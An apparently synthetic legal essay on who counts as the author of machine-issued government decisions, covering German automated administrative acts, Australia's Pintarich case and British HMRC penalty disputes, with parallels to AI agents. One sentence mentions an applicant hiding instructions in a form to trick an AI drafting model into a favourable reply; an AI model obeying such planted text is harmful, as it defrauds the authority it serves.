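# Who Is the Author of a Machine's Act? Automated Government Decisions and the Legal Attribution of AI Agents

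## Government decisions made by machines, and what AI agents have in common with them

Automated administrative decisions are decisions that a public authority issues by computer, sometimes without any staff member looking at the individual file. They include tax assessments, fee notices and vehicle registrations. Such a decision can require a person to pay money or refuse something they applied for, so lawyers have had to work out whose decision it is when no official made it. AI agents, which order goods, make payments and write to people for a firm or a private person, raise a similar question outside government. In both settings the answer depends on attribution, the legal rule that treats an act as that of a particular person or institution. Government has decades of statutes and court rulings on attribution, so it is a natural place to look for precedents.

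### What an administrative act is, and why it binds

An administrative act is a decision by a public authority that binds a particular person, such as a tax assessment, a permit or a fine. The idea owes much to the German jurist Otto Mayer. Ludwigs and Velling (2023) recount in *Vollautomatisierte Verwaltungsakte im deutschen Recht* that Mayer's 1895 textbook described it as an official pronouncement that fixes what the law is to be for one subject in one case. The modern German definition covers every order, decision or other sovereign measure by which an authority settles an individual case in public law, with direct legal effect on someone outside the authority. Bavaria's administrative procedure act, the BayVwVfG, has the same wording in *Art. 35 Begriff des Verwaltungsakts*.

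Each part of that definition excludes something. A tax rate in a statute applies to everybody and doesn't decide an individual case. A memo from one official to another has no effect outside the administration. A town hall that buys printer paper makes an ordinary contract, like any other customer.

An administrative act has a force that most private communications lack. A plumber whose customer refuses to pay must win in court before he can collect, whereas a German tax office can collect on its own assessment, and the taxpayer has to object or sue in time. The act takes effect when the authority notifies the person concerned. Under *Art. 43 Wirksamkeit des Verwaltungsakts* of the Bavarian act, which again matches the federal text, it then stays valid until someone withdraws it, revokes it or otherwise sets it aside, or until it lapses.

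An assessment can therefore be wrong and still bind. The exception is a void act, which has no effect. Under German law, an act is void only if its defect is both especially serious and obvious, or appears in a short statutory list, which includes written acts that do not reveal the issuing authority. This rule is strict because nobody could safely build on a permit if any neighbour could treat a legal flaw in it as cancelling it. But mistakes remain binding when people fail to challenge them, and a computer can repeat one mistake in thousands of letters.

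### How much of the decision the machine makes

The weakest form of automation is decision support, in which the computer advises and an official decides. Conticelli (2026), in *Administrative Decisions Affecting Individuals*, discusses an invented example. A Ms Tramp applies for a licence to sell newspapers and maps from a kiosk, an AI programme gives the local authority an opinion, and the authority then refuses her. (Conticelli calls this procedure "semi-automated". Usage in the field is loose.)

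In partial automation, the machine produces some of the content of the decision itself. Ludwigs and Velling describe the standard picture in the German literature, in which an official establishes the facts and a program applies the rule to them. For a student grant, for example, a caseworker might check the family's income papers and enter the figures, and the computer would calculate the monthly sum.

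In full automation, the machine also establishes the facts, and no human looks at the individual case before the decision takes effect. The usual German example is the broadcasting fee notice. Households pay a flat fee for public radio and television, and the regional broadcaster sends a formal notice to those that fall behind. *§ 10a Vollständig automatisierter Erlass von Bescheiden* allows a computer to issue this notice so long as the broadcaster has neither discretion, meaning freedom to choose among several lawful outcomes, nor a "margin of assessment", meaning latitude in judging whether a loosely worded condition is met.

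These levels are harder to separate in practice. Ludwigs and Velling argue that an act remains fully automated when a clerk corrects an address or posts the letter, because the content stays the same. Other cases stop being fully automated partway through. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer (2026), in *Germany*, list three ways this happens to a German tax return: the office's risk software flags it, an official picks it for a random check, or the taxpayer asks for a human in a special section of the form. Even the textbook example is open to dispute. A Bavarian court did not accept that the broadcaster had issued its notices fully automatically, in a ruling reproduced in the state's online law collection, Gesetze Bayern (2020).

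Software meant to support a decision can also end up making it. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer describe a case about Schufa, a German company that scores people's creditworthiness for banks. The European Court of Justice held that the score itself counts as an automated decision when it largely determines whether the bank refuses credit. This protects people against officials or bankers who accept the computer's suggestion without scrutiny. It also replaces the question of whether a human took part, which is fairly easy to answer, with the question of how much the human's part mattered, which is hard to prove either way.

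### From mainframes to statutes

German lawyers took up the subject when mainframe computers arrived in offices that handled cases in bulk. Karl Zeidler published a book on the mechanisation of administration in 1959, followed by Hans Peter Bull on administration by machines in 1964 and the sociologist Niklas Luhmann on law and automation in 1966. Zeidler and Bull disagreed about whether an administrative act needs a human will behind it, and scholars were still arguing about this after 2017. Authorities adopted automation before the question was settled. During the 1960s, according to Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer, they automated routine mass procedures in finance, social administration and personnel.

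When Germany codified its administrative procedure in 1976, the statute already provided for acts issued "with the help of automatic devices". In such cases, authorities could skip the hearing, leave out the reasons and send the letter unsigned. The main justification was that the computers of the day had little storage. Ludwigs and Velling think this argument no longer holds, but they would keep the exemption from signing, since a signature makes little sense on a letter produced entirely by a machine.

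Full automation became possible only with a reform of tax procedure. Since 1 January 2017, Section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act has allowed an authority to issue an act entirely by automatic means if a legal provision permits it for that kind of case and the decision involves neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. An internal guideline from the authority does not count as permission. The parliamentary committee behind the clause reasoned that exercising discretion requires a human will. The looser parallel rules for tax and social benefits allow full automation unless something about the case calls for an official.

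Section 35a also created a small problem, because some fully automated acts were much older than the rule. German lawyers class a traffic light as a machine that issues orders to road users, but no special provision permitted it. Ludwigs and Velling report two solutions, which are to read Section 35a narrowly or to find the permission in the existing traffic rules.

The broadcasters received their one-sentence rule in June 2020. Austria, where the Constitutional Court had already required a specific statutory basis for automated decisions, passed a law in autumn 2026 that also covers AI.

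### Eleven legal systems compared

The widest recent comparison is a 2026 special issue of the *Italian Journal of Public Law*. According to Ferrari Zumbini (2026), in *Automated Administrative Decisions and Comparative Studies*, national experts responded to six general questions and seven hypothetical cases for ten countries and the European Union. They finished their reports at the end of 2024, and the research team updated only the Italian and American ones, in October 2025, so the Austrian report describes the law before the 2026 act.

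Most of the eleven legal systems have no general legal basis, in the constitution or in administrative procedure law, that expressly authorises automated decisions. This is the main finding of *Regulatory Framework, Procedural Requirements, and Infrastructural Aspects of Automated Administrative Decisions* (Ferrari Zumbini, 2026). The table gives each system's legal basis and Ferrari Zumbini's grading of how heavily its authorities automate.

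| System | Legal footing | Extent of automation |
|---|---|---|
| China | No statute on automated public decisions; a data protection law that covers state bodies on paper | High |
| United States | Executive orders and budget-office memoranda | High |
| Estonia | Separate laws for each sector | High |
| Italy | Case law; since 2025 a general article on AI in public administration | Medium |
| Spain | A statutory definition since 2015; regional laws differ | Medium |
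| France | Official definitions; a code with strong transparency duties | Medium |
| Netherlands | Sector laws and policy guidelines | Medium |
| United Kingdom | No specific statute; general public law and data protection set the limits | Medium |
| Germany | Section 35a, plus a permitting provision for each field | Low |
| Austria (before the 2026 act) | A specific statute for each field; a general rule for tax | Low |
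| European Union | The AI Act, for the EU's own bodies | Not graded |

Ferrari Zumbini counts two exceptions, the EU and Italy, but neither gives a machine general permission to decide alone. The EU's AI Act does not expressly deal with the exercise of public power by algorithm, and the Italian article limits AI to a supporting role and leaves a human solely responsible for the decision. Germany's Section 35a addresses the subject more directly, but it also requires the authority to rely on a second provision.

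Legislation does not match use either. Germany has one of the most explicit statutes but is in the lowest group for use, while Estonia automates almost everywhere with no general rule. Part of the reason in Germany is distrust of the state's handling of personal data. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer quote the constitution of the German state of Bremen, which says that "Man outranks technology and machines". Outside tax, they could name only two established examples of full automation, the fee notice and the registration of motor vehicles.

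### AI agents and their principals

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that chooses and carries out steps, such as ordering, paying or writing to others, towards a goal someone has set. The firm or person it acts for is the principal. Suppose a manufacturer uses an agent to manage its stock of ball bearings. The agent detects that supplies are low, requests prices from three dealers, negotiates with one of them and orders 4,000 bearings, and no employee reads the order before it goes out. Or suppose a traveller asks an agent to book a flight to Lisbon for less than 200 euros. The agent compares airlines, accepts one company's terms and pays with the traveller's card.

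The dealer who receives that order is in a similar position to a household that receives a fee notice. Each has a message with legal consequences that nobody on the sending side has read, and each needs to know who can be held to it. But a tax office gets its legal power to make a decision from a statute, and the decision binds a citizen who never agreed to it, whereas an agent gets its power from the principal's consent, and its promises chiefly bind the principal. German law also generally keeps full automation away from decisions that involve a choice, but people use agents so that a machine will choose.

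### Four questions in one fine

Disputes over machine-made acts tend to confuse four questions: whether a legally effective act exists, whose act it is, how to prove its origin, and who pays if it is wrong. A hypothetical fine shows how much the answers can differ.

A tax office's computer fines a baker 250 euros for filing her return late, and no official has seen the case. The rules follow the German pattern. She had filed on time, but a contractor that scans the office's post recorded the wrong date.

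The letter is an administrative act because it is addressed to her, sets a sum and is meant to have direct legal effect. Its mistake is not nearly obvious enough to make it void, so she owes the 250 euros until the office or a court sets the fine aside. If the computer had only sent a reminder of the deadline, there would be no act to set aside.

The fine is the tax office's act, even though the only human mistake happened at the contractor. Taxpayers in Britain have litigated whether a computer-issued penalty must also be the decision of a particular officer.

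It can be hard to prove that an authority sent such a letter. German law lets the letter omit the signature and the official's name, provided that it shows which authority issued it, but a letterhead is easy to copy. If a swindler sent the baker an identical page, it would not be an administrative act, yet she could not tell the two apart by reading them. The office could do so only if it had kept a record of what its computer sent.

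Even when a fine is undoubtedly the tax office's act, the contractor or the baker may end up bearing the loss. Setting the fine aside relieves the baker of the 250 euros but leaves her with, say, 180 euros in accountant's fees. Whether the state must compensate her for those fees depends on separate rules, and whether it can then recover the money from the contractor depends on their contract.

In *Keine Befreiung von der Rundfunkbeitragspflicht aus Gewissensgründen* (2021), Bavaria's higher administrative court, the VGH München, ruled on two broadcasting fee notices that the claimant had received in 2016, with 383.50 euros at stake. The claimant argued that the notices were void because a program had issued them, no official's will stood behind them, and no law at the time allowed this. The lack of an official's decision is weak grounds for concluding that there was no act, and the judges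 did not draw that conclusion. They left open whether full automation had been lawful in 2016, because an employee had reviewed the notices after the claimant objected and the broadcaster had then sent a signed decision. In their view, that human decision would have cured the defect even if the notices had initially been void.

The bearings order raises the same separate questions: whether it is a valid order or a meaningless string of text, whether it is the manufacturer's or came from an agent that had no authority to place it, and whether the dealer can show that it left the manufacturer's systems. If the agent ordered 40,000 bearings when the factory needed 4,000, someone also has to cover the cost of the other 36,000.

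## Does a machine's output count as a decision?

The baker's fine binds her although nobody at the tax office thought about her case. Some lawyers think an authority makes a decision only if somebody reaches a conclusion by a mental process and then expresses it outwardly, for instance by sending a letter. On the rival definition, the outward expression is enough. An official's thinking may still matter, but only to the later question of whether the decision was lawful.

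When people write the letters, the two definitions nearly always give the same answer, because officials usually mean what they send. The definitions can give different answers when a computer writes the letter and nobody checks it. The Federal Court of Australia had to choose between them in *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), a dispute over more than 300,000 Australian dollars, and its three judges split two to one.

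### The letter to Mr Pintarich

Joseph Pintarich filed his tax returns for 2010 to 2013 late. In November 2014 the Australian Taxation Office sent him a statement of account for $1,156,787.72, including about $821,000 in tax and about $335,000 in general interest charge, the interest that runs on unpaid tax. The office may waive this interest, for example when special circumstances make that fair. Pintarich's accountant asked it to waive all the interest, and blamed the delay on a long divorce case.

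The request went to Ian Celantano, an officer in Hobart. He and Pintarich spoke by telephone in early December and came away with different ideas of what they had agreed. According to Celantano's note, Pintarich would pay the tax in full while the office considered the interest. Pintarich remembered Celantano telling him that if he paid by February "it will all be over and done with". He also remembered asking for this in writing, so that he could take it to the bank.

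Celantano then typed some details into one of hundreds of bulk-letter templates on the system. The computer produced a letter dated 8 December with a Deputy Commissioner's printed name at the bottom. The letter went out from another location without Celantano having read it. Woellner (2020), in *It is a bad look*, adds that the limits of the office's system prevented Celantano from proofreading the final version.

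In the letter, the tax office agreed to accept a lump sum of $839,115.43 by 30 January 2015, and called this a "payout figure" that included estimated interest up to that date. The sum was about $17,000 more than the tax alone and about $318,000 less than the November account. Celantano could never explain how the sentence about interest came to be in the letter.

Pintarich's bank, ANZ, lent him money on the basis of the letter, and he paid the whole sum on the last permitted day. In the meantime he had received further statements of account, each showing a larger balance, which the tax office later used against him. When his accountant asked in February what was going on, Celantano replied that the request for a waiver was still under review. In May 2015 the office refused most of the request. In August it said that the December letter had been "issued in error" and put the remaining debt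 at $361,222.47. After he applied again, it granted a partial waiver in May 2016, admitting that its letter had led him to borrow.

Pintarich argued that the office had already used its power to waive the interest in December 2014, so it could not decide the matter again in 2016. Both sides accepted that a December decision would make the later one invalid. The case therefore depended on whether the December letter expressed a decision about the interest.

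### Two judges find no decision

Justices Moshinsky and Derrington agreed with Pintarich that the letter, read naturally, meant the lump sum would settle both the tax and the interest. Pintarich still lost, because in their view a decision to waive interest needs "a mental process of reaching a conclusion" as well as an outward expression of that conclusion. Celantano had reached a conclusion about the payment date but not about the interest, so the letter contained a decision only about the date. He did not think he could waive so much interest, because an internal policy capped officers of his rank at $75,000, although his legal authority had no limit.

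Moshinsky and Derrington took their two-part test from an older refugee case, *Semunigus*. A tribunal member there had signed his ruling and handed it to the registry, and a late submission arrived the same day. Nobody doubted that the member had made up his mind, so the court only had to settle when his ruling became final. Moshinsky and Derrington acknowledged this difference but applied the test anyway. They also described the test as a general statement that might not suit every issue, which makes their ruling narrower than it first appears. The ruling concerned a discretionary power, and nobody in the case claimed that a computer had exercised it.

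They conceded that the outcome might seem unfair and that people might be less able to rely on government letters. But they said the facts were unusual, and that an authority would usually need evidence to show that a letter did not reflect a real conclusion. This safeguard is weak because the evidence about an officer's state of mind comes from the officer and their employer. Here it consisted largely of Celantano's testimony, his telephone note and what he did afterwards.

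At the hearing, the court asked whether Pintarich wanted to argue that he had a contract with the tax office, or that the office could not go back on a statement he had relied on (estoppel). He tried, but the judges refused permission because he had raised neither point at trial, where the office might have brought other evidence. The case therefore leaves open whether relying on a computer-generated letter can ever protect a taxpayer when the office has made no decision.

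### Kerr's dissent

Justice Kerr read the letter as his colleagues did, but thought they should have asked instead whether the officer's conduct fell within the agency's normal practices and whether the world at large would understand the result as a decision. Celantano had the authority, had the request in front of him, and meant to send a letter. Nothing had warned Pintarich that the letter was a mistake.

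Kerr supported this with some everyday comparisons. A court order is still an order when it doesn't match what the judge intended, and the judge has a procedure for correcting slips. An official who dictates a letter, gets it back garbled and signs it without checking has still made the decision in the letter. But a dog catcher who issues a tax demand has made no decision, because tax is not part of the job. Kerr's definition therefore requires the letter to come from someone with power over the subject, however convincing it looks.

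He also found it artificial that the tax office stood by the letter's payment deadline while disowning the rest. If officials could do this, he argued, they could renounce any decision by testifying that they had meant something else. He added that the bank might also lose out, a possibility neither side had mentioned, because it might never have lent the money without the letter.

The tax office could have accepted that Celantano had made a decision and argued that his mistake was serious enough to invalidate it, but it chose not to. Australian law sometimes lets an authority treat a decision as void on that ground and start again. The court would then have examined how serious the error was, which outsiders can check, instead of what Celantano had been thinking.

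Kerr accepted that a decision usually involves a person reaching a conclusion, but thought this might soon be "an artefact of the past" because many federal departments were already using computers to make decisions in bulk.

### Australian law since 2018

The High Court, Australia's highest, refused to hear an appeal in October 2018. Huggins (2018), in *Automated Processes and Administrative Law*, called this a missed opportunity and doubted that such cases would stay rare, since a journalist had already listed 29 provisions that let computers make decisions for 11 federal agencies. In the Senate, a senior tax official agreed that the mistaken letter looked bad and promised steps to make automated letters reliable. Woellner accepts that the office may have been technically right about the law, but thinks it was harsh to insist on the interest when its own error had caused the problem.

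Parliament has dealt with the problem mostly one statute at a time. A typical clause, known as a deeming rule, lets a computer program make a certain kind of decision and treats the result as the agency's own. Kerr cited an early example from the Business Names Registration Act 2011. In their Senate submission, *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment*, Brennan, Sacher and Santow (2026) put the number of such provisions at 46 as of 2024, many without any safeguards.

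The Office of Parliamentary Counsel (OPC), which drafts federal bills, now treats a clause of this kind as compulsory. Its *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026) requires express legislative authority for a system that itself makes an administrative decision. This fits the majority's view in *Pintarich* because it assumes that a program's output does not count as a decision unless a statute makes it one. OPC's earlier drafting direction, *Automated decision making* (2025), warns that Senate committees will check whether a bill hands evaluative judgments to a machine, such as whether someone is "a fit and proper person".

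The most far-reaching clause so far came in a May 2026 bill to amend the National Disability Insurance Scheme, which funds support for people with disabilities. As introduced, the bill let the head of the scheme's agency use programs for decisions that involve exercising a discretion, making an evaluative judgment or forming a state of mind. The majority in *Pintarich* had insisted on a mental process, but the bill allowed a program to supply a legal substitute for one. Brennan and colleagues knew of no precedent in Australian law and wanted such automation barred unless it clearly benefits the person concerned. UTS (2026), the university that hosts their institute, argued in June that a discretionary decision has no single right answer for a program to reach.

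The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026) describes a July amendment requiring the agency to publish details of certain automated arrangements at least seven days before they start. According to NDIS (2026), Parliament passed the bill on 19 August and the Governor-General signed it the next day.

Australia has no general statute on automated decisions. A Royal Commission recommended in July 2023 that the government consider one, after finding that "Robodebt", an automated scheme for recovering welfare debts, had been unlawful. The Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025) records a public consultation that ended in January 2025. Kate Chaney, an independent MP, introduced the *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026) on 7 September 2026 to push the government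 to act sooner. The government is unlikely to support it because it is developing its own safeguards, according to a report on her own website. From 10 December 2026, companies must disclose in their privacy policies what types of decisions computer programs make (techpartner.news, *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies*, 2026). People may learn from these disclosures that a machine was involved, but the duty to disclose does not settle whether the machine's output counts as a decision.

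### The German dispute about human will

German lawyers had this argument half a century earlier, over the word "measure" in the definition of an administrative act. In 1959 Zeidler argued that a sovereign measure is an exercise of human will, so a machine's output cannot be an administrative act. Bull and others replied that the responsible officials exercise their will earlier, when they decide to hand a procedure over to the machine, and that this makes the results the authority's own. Ludwigs and Velling find the reply convincing, and a higher administrative court in North Rhine-Westphalia reached the same result in 2021.

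The reply works well for a rule-based system, which follows rules written by people. Suppose the head of a tax office approves a program that fines everyone 250 euros for a late return. The approval covers the baker's fine in advance, as a standing order covers next month's rent. It is harder to say that the head of the office willed the results of a programming error. And a learned model, which derives its behaviour from training data, can produce results that nobody expected. Ludwigs and Velling make this point about self-learning systems, which they think German administration does not yet use. With such systems, the officials' will is only that the machine should decide, whatever the result, and the theory is hard to distinguish from the view that outward expression is enough.

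Traffic lights provide another reply to Zeidler. Nobody wills that a particular driver should stop at 8:14 on a Tuesday, yet German law treats a red light as a general order, a type of administrative act addressed to everyone who fits a description, here everyone approaching the junction. If each act needed a will directed at the individual case, drivers could ignore red lights. This is a good argument against the strictest version of the will requirement, but it doesn't prove much more. A traffic light makes no finding about the driver and has nothing to weigh, whereas Celantano had to consider whether a man's divorce excused four years of late returns. Even for the simpler task of marking multiple-choice exams by machine, some German scholars want to check in each case whether the marking is the final act or only a preparatory step.

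Permits can also arise through delay. Under Section 42a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, a permit counts as granted if the authority has not decided by a deadline, normally three months, and a specific law provides for this for that kind of permit. An applicant can thus get a permit because nobody dealt with the file. The permit has legal force although nobody willed it, so that force cannot depend on a human will. However, the statute only treats the permit as granted, and applies the rules on challenging administrative acts by analogy, which suggests that its drafters did not regard silence as an act at all. The example shows that a legislature can attach the consequences of a decision to something that isn't one, as the Australian computer clauses may also do, but it is poor evidence of what the word "decision" means on its own.

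Australian judges have gone a little further without a statute of that kind. In a 2015 case that Pintarich's lawyers relied on, a council granted one organiser a permit for a polo tournament on a beach, and a rival had applied for the same beach on the same day. The court held that the council had also decided to refuse the rival, even though nobody had separately considered doing so. The majority in *Pintarich* distinguished this case because it concerned access to a review body and because one permit necessarily excluded the other.

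Section 35a, the German rule of 2017 on fully automated acts, has mostly ended the dispute in practice. The dispute could still matter in Bremen and Thuringia, which had no equivalent provision when Ludwigs and Velling wrote, though the two scholars think EU data protection law would require a specific legal basis there anyway. The rule retains the idea of a human will by excluding discretionary decisions. But a legislature can depart from this exclusion in a special statute, and many scholars would allow full automation where an authority's general guidelines leave only one lawful outcome.

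### Three difficult letters

Suppose a benefits office tests new software on its live address list by mistake, and 600 people receive notices granting them 900 euros each. Nobody meant to send them. If a decision needs a mental process, there are no decisions here, and recipients who have already spent the money must look for some other protection. The rival definition, which looks to the outward expression, probably gives the same answer in its sensible forms. Kerr relied on the fact that an authorised officer, with the request before him, had deliberately caused a letter to go out. Under German law, it also generally matters whether the authority meant to release the document. So even lawyers who use the rival definition require that somebody meant to send the document, though not that anybody willed its content.

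A correct computer assessment that nobody has read is by far the most common case, and it is the hardest one for the mental-process definition. The taxpayer owes the sum, but under a strict reading of the definition the assessment is only a printout, which she could ignore or attack years later. The Bavarian claimant with the two broadcasting fee notices tried an argument of this kind, and British taxpayers have tried something similar with automatic penalties. But a refund notice that no official has read would be just as worthless, so taxpayers as a group would gain little. In practice legislatures pass deeming rules, and the result then depends on whether a clause covers that particular type of letter, which the recipient cannot easily know. If outward expression is enough for a decision, the assessment binds her unless she objects in time, and she loses nothing by this when the sum is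 correct.

An AI model writes the third letter. An official has 80 requests to waive interest, asks the model to draft replies from the files, and sends them all unread. One reply waives 12,000 euros and gives sensible-sounding reasons. If the official had privately decided to refuse, this is the same as Kerr's garbled dictation. If the official had no view on any of the files, then on the majority's test in *Pintarich* the whole batch contains no decisions, even among the refusals, and the reasons in the letters describe thinking that no official did. The odd sentence in the Pintarich letter was a stray from a template, but here the reasons fit the recipient's own circumstances, so she is much less likely to notice that something has gone wrong. The majority thought such cases were unlikely to arise often, which also looks doubtful once officials draft this way every day.

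If only the outward expression matters, all 80 decisions exist, and a person whose request failed can ask a court to set the refusal aside because nobody exercised the discretion that the law requires. The main advantage of this definition seems to be that the recipient can challenge the authority's failure to think, whereas on the majority's test the authority can use that failure as a reason why it owes the recipient nothing.

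### Who can exploit each definition

If a decision requires a mental process, recipients cannot rely on a letter that grants them something, because they cannot know whether an official really considered it. The authority is best placed to exploit this, since it can wait to see which letters prove expensive and then call an officer to testify that nobody considered them. It may even resist a court's review of a harsh letter by arguing that there is no decision to review. Some debtors could use the same argument to escape correct assessments, though only until Parliament passed a law treating automated outputs as decisions.

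If outward expression is enough for a decision, the people harmed are those who receive wrong demands and fail to object in time, perhaps because they are busy, frightened or unable to follow the letter. An authority could exploit this by sending large numbers of unchecked demands. People granted a benefit by mistake could try to keep it. Where AI writes the letters, an applicant could also commit fraud by hiding instructions to the model in his form to obtain a favourable reply.

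These abuses are easier to control, because rules about correcting decisions already exist. Section 48 of the German act lets an authority take back an unlawful decision that grants money, but the authority must respect the recipient's reliance where that deserves protection, which it does not if the recipient obtained the decision by deceit. Under an equivalent rule in Australia, the court in *Pintarich* would have faced a different question, whether the tax office could justify taking back its letter from a man who had borrowed a large sum because of it. Private law also gives customers some protection of this kind, as when an airline tried and failed to disown its chatbot's advice.

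## Whose decision it is: the officer, the office or the institution

A statute that creates a power to fine people gives that power to an officer, a minister or a whole department. When a computer produces the fine, the recipient can ask whether that officer, minister or department really acted. The law has three ways of naming an author for such an act.

The law can require that a particular official made the decision or at least authorised it. It can use a deeming rule to treat the machine's output as the act of an office-holder, such as a minister or the head of a tax office, whether or not that person knew about it. Or it can treat the institution itself as the author, without attributing the decision to any individual.

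If the law requires a particular official to make the decision, the baker's fine for filing late stands only if the tax office can point to somebody who decided to fine her or approved the process that produced the fine. Under a deeming rule, the fine might belong to the head of the tax office, even if the head has never heard of her. If the institution is the author, it is enough that the tax office sent the fine. British tax law moved from requiring an official to accepting the department as author in less than seven years, in a series of disputes about late tax returns.

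### Khan Properties and the missing officer

Khan Properties, a British company, should have filed a tax return by 31 March 2017. HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, sent the company a penalty notice before the return arrived on 16 May. According to Taxation's *Computer is not a person* (2017), the notice came from HMRC's corporation tax service and named nobody, although it contained the words "I attach". The company appealed to the First-tier Tribunal, where British tax disputes start.

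The penalty rested on section 100 of the Taxes Management Act 1970, which lets an authorised "officer of the Board" (an old term for an HMRC officer) impose a penalty at the amount that "in his opinion, is correct or appropriate". Judge Richard Thomas held that the section required a "flesh and blood human being" to decide on the penalty, though a computer could then carry out the instruction. He also wanted the officer's name on the notice, because the taxpayer has to address the appeal to that officer. Ross Martin's *Computer not permitted to issue penalties*, a summary on a British tax website, quotes his remark that the notice had no name on it "unless it is a Mr or Ms C.T. Services, which seems unlikely". HMRC had also supplied an extract from its computer manual showing that the system issued these penalties automatically.

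Thomas had a stronger basis for requiring a human decision than for requiring a name on the notice. Section 100 refers to an officer's opinion, and a program that looks up a fixed amount has no opinion. Mazars' *Company tax return late filing penalty must be issued by an individual* (2017) explains that he also looked for a tax provision like the one in social security law that lets a computer make decisions. He found none, although Parliament evidently knew how to write one. Section 100 does not mention a name on the notice, so he had to infer that requirement from the rules on appeals.

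Thomas confined the ruling to this type of company penalty. He would have cancelled the penalty anyway because Khan had a reasonable excuse. Its accountant had never missed a deadline before, and the company had paid the tax on time. First-tier rulings also do not bind other tribunals.

Other judges still took the same view. In the First-tier Tribunal's *Expion Silverstone Ltd v Revenue & Customs* (2018), Judge Nigel Popplewell considered three penalties totalling £1,750, for which the only evidence was a one-page computer printout. He ordered HMRC to name the officer who had decided on the penalties and to explain how and when. HMRC asked for more time because the question went "to the heart of how penalties are issued". After more than two months it replied that its computers had issued the penalties automatically and that it could not name anyone. Popplewell cancelled them. He also pointed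 out that HMRC itself had argued in an earlier case, *Donaldson*, that section 100 required a decision by an authorised officer, to distinguish it from the rules for another kind of penalty that did not.

### An officer's authority without a name

That different kind of penalty covers most late personal returns. Schedule 55 to the Finance Act 2009 leaves it to "HMRC" instead of an officer. The penalty is £100 at first, then £10 a day after three months (up to £900 in daily penalties), and after six months another £300 or 5 per cent of the tax, whichever is more. *Khan Properties* did not affect these penalties. But a return can be late only if it has been requested, and section 8 of the 1970 Act requires the request to come in a notice "given" by an officer.

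Nigel Rogers and Craig Shaw both received such penalties. In 2018 a First-tier judge, working only from the papers, cancelled the penalties because no named officer had given the notices to file. Neither man had raised the point, and HMRC had had no chance to answer it. HMRC appealed, and the Upper Tribunal ruled in *Commissioners for Her Majesty's Revenue and Customs v Rogers and Shaw* (2019).

The judges decided that the notice had to be given with an officer's authority but did not have to name the officer. The person behind the notice must have the status of an HMRC officer, since a police constable, for example, could not order someone to file a tax return. But the tax statutes let one officer finish what another began and give a notice in another's name, which does not fit with a rule that ties each notice to one identified person.

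HMRC then had to prove that officers had authorised the notices, which it did with statements from four of them. A team of officers writes and updates the criteria for deciding who must file. Computers scan HMRC's database for people who meet the criteria, and a few officers check a sample of 200 cases by hand. HMRC sends the electronic notices itself, while a contractor called Communisis posts the paper ones. Rogers and Shaw objected that a computer had selected them and an outside firm had posted the notices. The tribunal ruled against both men, holding that officers had chosen the criteria and could leave the rest to machines, administrative staff and contractors.

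Bull had used much the same reasoning against Zeidler in the German dispute. In the British version, HMRC also had to show in court that officers had set up the procedure, and how much proof it needed depended on whether the taxpayer contested the point. Keith Gordon (2020), a barrister who had already seen HMRC drop several similar penalties before a hearing, pointed out in *An officer and an automaton* that evidence from one person's case does not count in another's, so other taxpayers could still make HMRC prove its process again.

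### Section 103 and the department's own name

The government had announced a fix on 31 October 2019, two months before the ruling. Section 103 of the *Finance Act 2020*, in force since 22 July 2020, provides that HMRC may do anything that tax legislation allows an officer to do, "whether by means involving the use of a computer or otherwise". Anything done this way has the same effect as if an officer had done it, even where the law requires a particular kind of officer. The section lists examples, including notices to file and penalties under section 100, the power at issue in *Khan Properties*.

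Parliament also treated the section as "always having been in force". It exempted only people who had won before 11 March 2020 because no officer had acted, and whose win still stood on that date. Expion could therefore keep its £1,750, as long as nobody had overturned its win, but a company with an identical notice whose tribunal ruled later could not use the same argument. Gordon had also wanted the law changed, because proving each case was a burden for everyone, but he urged the government to limit the change to future notices because of its effect on taxpayers' human rights.

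HMRC's technical note presented the change as a clarification and promised that "nothing will change for taxpayers". This was at best half true. Most people who received an automatic penalty would never have challenged its authorship, but for those who did, the clause could decide the case, as it did for Peter Marano.

Section 103 also fits badly with the wording of section 100, which still refers to the amount the officer thinks is right. A department has no opinion apart from those of its staff. If its computer applies a fixed table, the only opinion involved belongs to whoever approved the table, and HMRC no longer has to identify that person.

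### The evidence in *Marano*

HMRC's records showed that it had sent Marano a notice to file on 6 April 2013. He did not try to file until 2017, and HMRC then assessed him for £5,744,219 and added two 5 per cent penalties totalling £574,422. His accountants had told HMRC about the capital gain that led to the bill, and he had voluntarily paid the tax on it during the 2012–13 tax year. He appealed and, among other things, made HMRC prove that an officer was responsible for the notice and the penalties.

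HMRC produced a microfiche, a printed copy of computer output, that gave a date and the taxpayer's name, address and taxpayer number. It also produced a computer record that listed the notice and the penalties as issued. Louise McGovern, a witness for HMRC, said the system had raised the two large penalties automatically, but nobody explained what any officer had done.

In 2020 the First-tier Tribunal inferred that HMRC staff must have designed or authorised the programs. The only alternatives it saw were that somebody had hacked the computer or that some artificial intelligence had been setting its own rules in 2013, and it found neither credible. The penalties also matched the amounts in the statute.

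In *Marano v Revenue and Customs Commissioners* (2023), the Upper Tribunal rejected this inference because it ignored ordinary explanations. A consultant could have written the program without any authority to choose who got a penalty, or an outside firm could have run the whole system and given HMRC access to it. HMRC had not even shown whose computers had produced the records. The judges accepted that HMRC had outsourced some functions in *Rogers and Shaw*, but they would not let it rely on the fuller evidence from that case. Their reasoning seems logically right, because a penalty that is correct to the pound shows only that whoever wrote the program had read the statute, which a contractor could have done.

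So under the old law Marano would have won this point, and HMRC needed section 103. Gordon, now acting for Marano, argued that the section didn't help. Tax law defines "HMRC" as the commissioners, who run the department, together with its officers. These are all people, he argued, so a person still had to authorise the notice. The judges thought this made the section nearly pointless, since it would only let officers or commissioners do what officers can already do. They read "HMRC" here as the department itself. The department had to prove only that the notice was its own, which Marano did not dispute.

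HMRC won, but its barrister's argument could have lost it the case. She conceded that section 103 does not allow HMRC to act with no human involvement, and described the section as a "limited deeming" that removes the need to prove that a human was involved. She added that HMRC should still show that its computer ran on HMRC's instructions. The judges observed that HMRC would lose on that test because it had offered no such evidence.

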